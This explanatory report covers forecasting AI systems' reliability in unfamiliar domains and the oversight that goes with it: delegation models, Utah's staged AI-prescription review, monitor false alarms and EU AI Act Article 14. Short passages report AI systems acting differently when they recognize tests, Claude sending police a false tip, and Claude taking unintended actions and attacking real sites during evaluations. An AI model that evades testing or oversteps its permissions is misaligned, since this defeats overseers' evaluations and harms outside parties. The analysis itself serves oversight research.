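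The observer also has to know the agent's goal. An agent that always asks before sending an email might value the manager's approval, or it might value speed and expect unapproved emails to cause delays. Levine notes that the same behavior fits many combinations of goal and world model, so an observer can't infer both from behavior alone.

All this testing also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a system can recognize a test, more tests of the same kind can't establish how it behaves elsewhere.

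### Knowing how the system was trained

Knowing how a system was trained can narrow down how it might behave if similar training has led to similar behavior before. In the parentheses experiment, no single-layer network learned the nesting rule, and all the single-layer networks trained with weight decay, a setting that discourages large internal values, learned to count. Someone who knew that a new network of this kind had a single layer and was trained with weight decay could therefore predict its answers to the unfamiliar strings with some confidence.

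The same knowledge was much less useful for deeper networks. Li and colleagues found that two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending partly on chance. Changing only the random starting values or the order of the training examples usually changed the share of unfamiliar strings a network rejected, in the most extreme cases by more than 90 percentage points.

An observer who knows what the developers rewarded can't be sure of the system's goal either. Levine points out that an agent trained to earn a reward often doesn't pursue that reward after deployment, especially when conditions differ from training. An observer who assumes it does may use the wrong goal in the calculations Bellot and colleagues describe.

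### Looking inside the system

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each network's rule from its internal activity on familiar strings. In some networks with two or three layers, they found components that tracked whether too many closing parentheses had appeared. Of the networks with such a component, 96% rejected more than half of the wrongly ordered strings. But the researchers found no such component in about a third of the networks that rejected more than half.

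The component was a sign of the nesting rule but not always its cause. When the researchers disrupted one type of the component, the networks got better at rejecting wrongly ordered strings. The component was still useful for prediction, but the researchers could only learn this by comparing many networks trained on the same task. Developers of a leading language model don't have hundreds of separately trained versions to compare.

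Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, looked for internal values that cause a model's answers. One task asked Meta's Llama 3 8B whether an item's price fell between two limits. The model has to check whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one, and earlier research had found where it stores these two results. Huang and colleagues copied the stored values from a new question into questions the model had answered correctly. If the answers changed as they should, the researchers predicted that the model would get the new question right.

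On ordinary price questions, this check ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the model's own confidence. When the researchers changed the currency format, the check's rate fell only to 86%, while the rate for confidence fell to 63%. The check was the best method in eight of ten such comparisons across five tasks.

The approach requires knowing how the model does the task, and it assumes that only irrelevant details change. Huang and colleagues had only a rough idea of the mechanism for multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. On these, the check was about as good as confidence when the questions were familiar and only slightly better than confidence when they added distracting text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for such methods.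 Judging whether a contract clause is risky is much less well defined than comparing a price with two limits, so someone inspecting the manager's assistant would first have to find out which internal values matter.

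## What this implies for oversight in new domains

A purchasing manager can't inspect her AI assistant's values, so she has to rely on forecasts when she oversees its first contract review. How often she expects it to succeed partly determines whether she gives it the contract, which of its conclusions she checks, and when she steps in.

### What a five-point error changes

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI system without checking the result, or delegate it and check. In the paper's main numerical example, she gains 8 units if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. She succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Doing the task herself is worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 4.5 units, before subtracting for her effort. Delegating it without checking takes no effort and is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35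 = 3.1 units.

Huang and colleagues also consider a worker who misjudges the AI by five points in either direction. The table applies their formulas to someone so bad at spotting the AI's mistakes that checking isn't worthwhile.

| Success rate she believes | Value she expects from delegating | She delegates if doing the task herself would cost more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 65% (correct) | 3.1 | 1.4 |
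| 70% | 3.8 | 0.7 |

Suppose the task takes her 1 unit of effort, so doing it herself is worth 3.5. If she knows the true rate, she does it herself. If she believes the rate is 70%, she delegates, expecting 3.8, but gets 3.1 on average. Her employer's average result falls further, from 7.2 to 4.9, because it gains 14 units from a success and loses 12 from a failure, while only 30% of her effort counts against it.

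Correct forecasts would not remove the problem. If doing the task herself lowered her payoff by 2 units, delegating would be best for her (3.1 against 2.5), but her employer would get 4.9 instead of 6.9. A colleague who underestimated the AI at 60% would do the task herself and accidentally give the employer the better result.

A five-point error has less effect on how carefully people check. A worker who thinks the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true rate is 65%, expects 30 mistakes in every 100 tasks instead of 35, so checking seems one-seventh less valuable. If she could catch at most two-thirds of the mistakes, and doing the task herself took 2 units of effort, she would put about an eighth less effort into checking and catch 56% of the mistakes instead of 59%. But if she assumed the 95% success rate of a familiar task such as email, she wouldn't check at all, because she would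 expect too few mistakes to make checking worthwhile.

The model doesn't include a user who watches the work and can stop it, but Bayes' rule gives an idea of the effect. Suppose a warning sign, such as an odd detour, is twice as common when the AI is going to fail as when it is going to succeed. If the true success rate is 65%, someone who knows this would raise their estimate of the chance of failure from 35% to 52% after seeing the sign. Someone who believes the success rate is 70% would raise theirs from 30% to 46%. If both people step in when they think failure is more likely than not, only the first will act.

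Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays to show how an institution could estimate the quantities in the model. The clinician matched expert diagnoses on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with AI, while the AI alone matched them on 14. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and caught only an estimated 9% of the AI's mistakes, based on the model. The two-case drop is far too small to test the theory, but the theory would predict a drop for a worker who delegates to save effort and checks poorly.

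### Utah's schedule for AI prescriptions

Instead of leaving each physician to guess how much checking an AI system needs, Utah has written a schedule into a pilot program. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorized its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill out a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Physicians do less checking as the number of patients grows, as described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

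| Patients | Physician review | Minimum duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least once a week | Eight weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | None given |

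The pilot can move forward only after it has covered enough patients, the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time, no patient has had a serious adverse event, and the state has approved the change in writing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system also can't have missed any "hard stops," the rules that make it refuse a case or refer it to a physician. If a severe adverse event happens later, the company has to report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

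The state also limited the AI to prescribing low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the AI has to turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and patients with severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the permission to 12 months and to the services in the company's proposal. All parties have to sign any change to it.

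### What a clean record would establish

Suppose every prescription has the same chance *p* of being a failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* prescriptions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 100 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, and with none in 500, it is 0.6%. A 0.6% failure rate would still mean about 60 failures among the next 10,000 patients.

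The first 100 patients provide less evidence about serious harm than this suggests, because two physicians approved each of their prescriptions. A lack of serious adverse events therefore reflects the physicians' judgment as well as the AI's. If the second stage covers the 101st to the 500th patient, only 400 people will have received prescriptions that no physician approved beforehand. If none of them has a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 0.75%, and that covers only harm that appears in time for the review.

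The 95% agreement test is looser. An AI that disagreed with physicians on 10% of cases in the long run would still have about a 6% chance of passing it on 100 cases. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether the AI is right. The AI may be right when a physician disagrees with it, and a physician who sees the AI's prescription first may go along with it even if it is wrong.

The formula also assumes that new patients resemble the ones physicians have already reviewed. Suppose 2% of patients have a rash that looks like acne in a face scan. About 10 of the first 500 would have it. If the AI handled all 10 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for such patients would still be 26% (using the exact formula, because 3/*n* is a poor approximation for such small numbers). If none of the 500 had the rash, those cases would put no limit on the failure rate for patients who do. An advertisement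 that attracted many people with the rash could raise the overall failure rate far above 0.6%, even if the AI didn't change.

Failures are rarely independent. An AI that misreads one photograph will probably misread many similar ones, so 500 patients with similar photographs provide less information than 500 patients with varied ones. Updating the AI also makes old cases less informative, because they describe a different system.

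Utah has already dealt with one version of this problem. An earlier pilot there uses an AI system from Doctronic to renew physicians' existing prescriptions for nearly 200 medications. The original agreement allowed the system to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs its own 250. With ten equally common groups, the old rule would have let them all advance after about 25 prescriptions each, when even a clean record leaves an upper bound of 11% on a group's error rate. With 250 per group, the bound is 1.2%.

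In the last stage of Nolla's pilot, the monthly sample gives physicians a good estimate of common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If the AI writes ten bad prescriptions in a month, a random 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all of them (0.9¹⁰). The separate review of side effects should catch some of them, but not a useless treatment that does no visible harm.

### Other ways to oversee unfamiliar work

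Tighter review is one of several ways to respond when an AI system enters a new domain. Each still requires someone to make a prediction, though not always about the system's success rate.

| Response | What someone still has to predict or notice | Main cost | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tighter review after a change of domain | That the domain has changed | Reviewers' time | Nobody notices the change, or reviewers miss the mistakes |
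| Permissions for each kind of task | Which actions could do harm | Interruptions | A harmful action falls into a permitted category |
| Testing in the new setting before release | Which cases will come up | Cases with known answers | Real cases differ from the test cases |
| Displays of known failure areas | Which cases resemble past failures | Collecting failures and keeping the list current | Users treat a missing warning as a sign of safety |
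| Automated monitors | What a failure will look like | False alarms | The monitor also fails on unfamiliar cases |

Biswas and colleagues found that people are slow to correct the expectations they carry over from earlier tasks, which is one reason for tighter review. A fixed period of full review protects people while they adjust. However, nobody appears to have compared harm in workplaces that require such a period with harm in workplaces that don't.

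Review also doesn't have to stay labor-intensive. If 5,000 people used Nolla's service once each, physicians would do 200 reviews in the first stage, 400 in the second and 450 in the third, about a fifth as many as if one physician reviewed every case. They would also review cases with side effects or referrals. The agreement requires signatures before the company can treat another condition, so the company is unlikely to enter a new domain without noticing. An office worker who moves from email to contracts has no similar requirement to alert them to the change.

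Setting permissions depends less on predicting whether an agent will succeed. Pochampally and colleagues recommend setting them separately for each kind of task, since the students in their experiment were happy to let an agent search files but wanted to approve an email before it was sent. They say current agents don't let users see the planned series of actions in advance or set permissions for each action. Their evidence covers only the preferences of 20 students, so it doesn't establish whether approval prevents harm. People who approve dozens of harmless actions a day may also stop reading the requests.

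An agent could also infer its limits from what its user has approved before. This would reduce interruptions on routine tasks but would be risky on novel ones. A manager who has approved a hundred emails to colleagues hasn't shown whether she would approve one to a supplier's lawyer. A written list of limits can also have gaps, like the one that let Claude send the police a false tip.

Testing in the new setting has better evidence behind it. In Bulut's simulations, a short test of well-chosen tasks closely predicted coding agents' success rates. A purchasing manager could similarly test the assistant on 30 old contracts whose problems her company's lawyers have already found. If the assistant found every serious problem, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 contracts without a failure, which few companies could supply. Old contracts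 may also lack whatever is unusual about the next one, and some systems behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

The evidence for showing users a system's known failures comes mostly from experiments in which warnings helped people correct the system, but the researchers knew exactly which cases were unusual. The designers of a contract assistant don't have a complete list of the contracts it will misread, and a clause with no warning may look safer than it is. Describing the system neutrally, as a tool instead of a colleague, could reduce some wrong expectations with little downside, but users still wouldn't know where it fails.

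Nolla's hard stops use the same kind of knowledge to refuse a case, such as one where the patient is pregnant, instead of warning the physician. This makes sense where experts can list the dangerous cases in advance and the system can reliably recognize them. The hard stops could still miss a patient who leaves something out of the questionnaire.

Automated monitors can cover more work than people can. When Huang, Tao and colleagues used a language model's internal values to predict whether it would answer price questions correctly, their check still ranked right answers above wrong ones 86% of the time after they changed the currency format. But they already knew how the model did that task. A monitor that relied only on an agent's stated confidence would be much less useful, because in tests by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell about as much on tasks agents completed as on tasks they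 failed.

When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can also be false. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 actions, it will flag 90 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real, and someone has to sort through all 1,089. In a new domain, the monitor's error rates may differ, and nobody will know by how much until people have reviewed some of the work themselves.

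### The dispute over human review

Most of these responses eventually send doubtful cases to a person, and people disagree about how much protection that provides. In an April letter to the state, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from a rule.

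The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the schedule itself, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" when physicians check only an initial set of cases before the AI acts independently. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, called the safeguards meaningful in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, pointing out that physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. Utah lists Mello among its advisers on healthcare AI, but Public Citizen also cites her work to support its warning.

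Early results from the Doctronic pilot fit both views. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, that the system tended to be too cautious, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. These results are encouraging, but the slides give no rates or numbers of cases. Reviewers could also have agreed with the AI either because it was right or because they didn't look closely enough to find a reason to object.

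Physicians could help distinguish those explanations by choosing a treatment from the patient's answers and photographs before seeing what the AI prescribed. A similar step seemed to help people correct the model's mistakes in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Requiring two reviewers, as Nolla's first stage does, helps most when they make different mistakes. If each physician independently missed 20% of bad prescriptions, both would miss 4%. But the second would catch almost none of the bad prescriptions the first missed if both deferred to the AI on the same cases.

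Huang and colleagues' model supports a different objection, which applies even to people who know exactly how good the AI is. If checking takes more effort than it is worth to the reviewer, she will check less than her employer would like. A better AI can make this worse. In their example, if the AI's true success rate rose from 65% to 70%, a worker who counts her effort as a loss of 1 unit would start delegating to the AI without checking its work. Her employer's average result would then fall from 7.2 to 6.2, even though she had predicted the AI's success rate correctly.

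Employers can respond by rewarding workers for checking the AI's work, if they can observe the checking. In the model, this makes more workers check, and fewer do worse work with AI than without it. Time pressure has the opposite effect. A worker who has no time to do the task herself and isn't good at finding the AI's mistakes delegates the task without checking the result. So a company that introduces AI to increase each person's workload may take away the time people need to review the AI's work well.

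### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include many of those used for hiring and for judging whether people can repay loans. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behavior, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers.

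This duty doesn't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a regulation amending the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, and delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. The rules for uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring, will apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Rules for other high-risk systems will follow, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. Even then, an assistant that reviews supply contracts would probably not count as high-risk.

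Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act as a whole demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only bought time. A more serious criticism is that Article 14 expects overseers to understand a system's limits, which people may not be able to do. Licensed pilots with thousands of hours in automated aircraft couldn't explain some of their autopilot's ordinary behavior, and even the developer of a language model may not know its limits in a new domain. A company could then satisfy the rule on paper by appointing an overseer who has little chance of catching the system's mistakes but will take the blame for them.

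Utah's pilots show that physicians can be responsible for prescriptions they haven't reviewed. Every prescription goes out under a physician's name and license, including those that no physician sees until a week later and, in the last stage, many that no physician ever sees, so the name doesn't make it any more likely that somebody has checked the prescription. The state has reduced the risk of physicians taking all the blame by requiring companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves, and patients can still sue.

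Article 14 of the EU AI Act is easier to defend as a duty on designers than as a requirement that overseers predict a system's mistakes. An overseer can benefit from a clear display, the authority to reject an answer or a way to stop the system without predicting its mistakes. Without a legal duty, a developer could leave these out to save money. The Act also requires developers to manage risks and meet accuracy standards, so human oversight isn't supposed to be the only safeguard.

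Human oversight works best where reviewers can recognize a bad answer from their own evidence, as a dermatologist can by looking at a patient's skin. It is weaker where checking means repeating most of the work, or where the system acts too quickly for anyone to intervene. Automation research also suggests that people who hand over more of a task may perform worse when they have to take it back, although evidence from experienced professionals is thin. A regulator could test oversight directly by inserting known mistakes into ordinary work and measuring how many of them the reviewers catch.

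### Limiting what a system can reach

Some safeguards work even when nobody correctly predicts what an AI system will do. In October 2026, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As long as the block works, Claude can't reach a real site, so testers don't have to predict which pages it will visit or whether it will submit a form. Similarly, Utah bans controlled substances in its prescribing pilots, so an AI system can't prescribe them even if it badly misjudges a patient.

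A block like this has to actually be in place. Claude's earlier attacks on real companies happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access, so the testers would have needed to check whether the connection was really off.

The restriction also makes some behavior harder to study. Developers can build copies of websites, but a copy may lack the unusual pages and forms that led to the unintended actions. Customers will still want agents that use the real internet. If Anthropic tests its models only on copies, the models will first use many real websites after release, when the company has less control over what they can reach.
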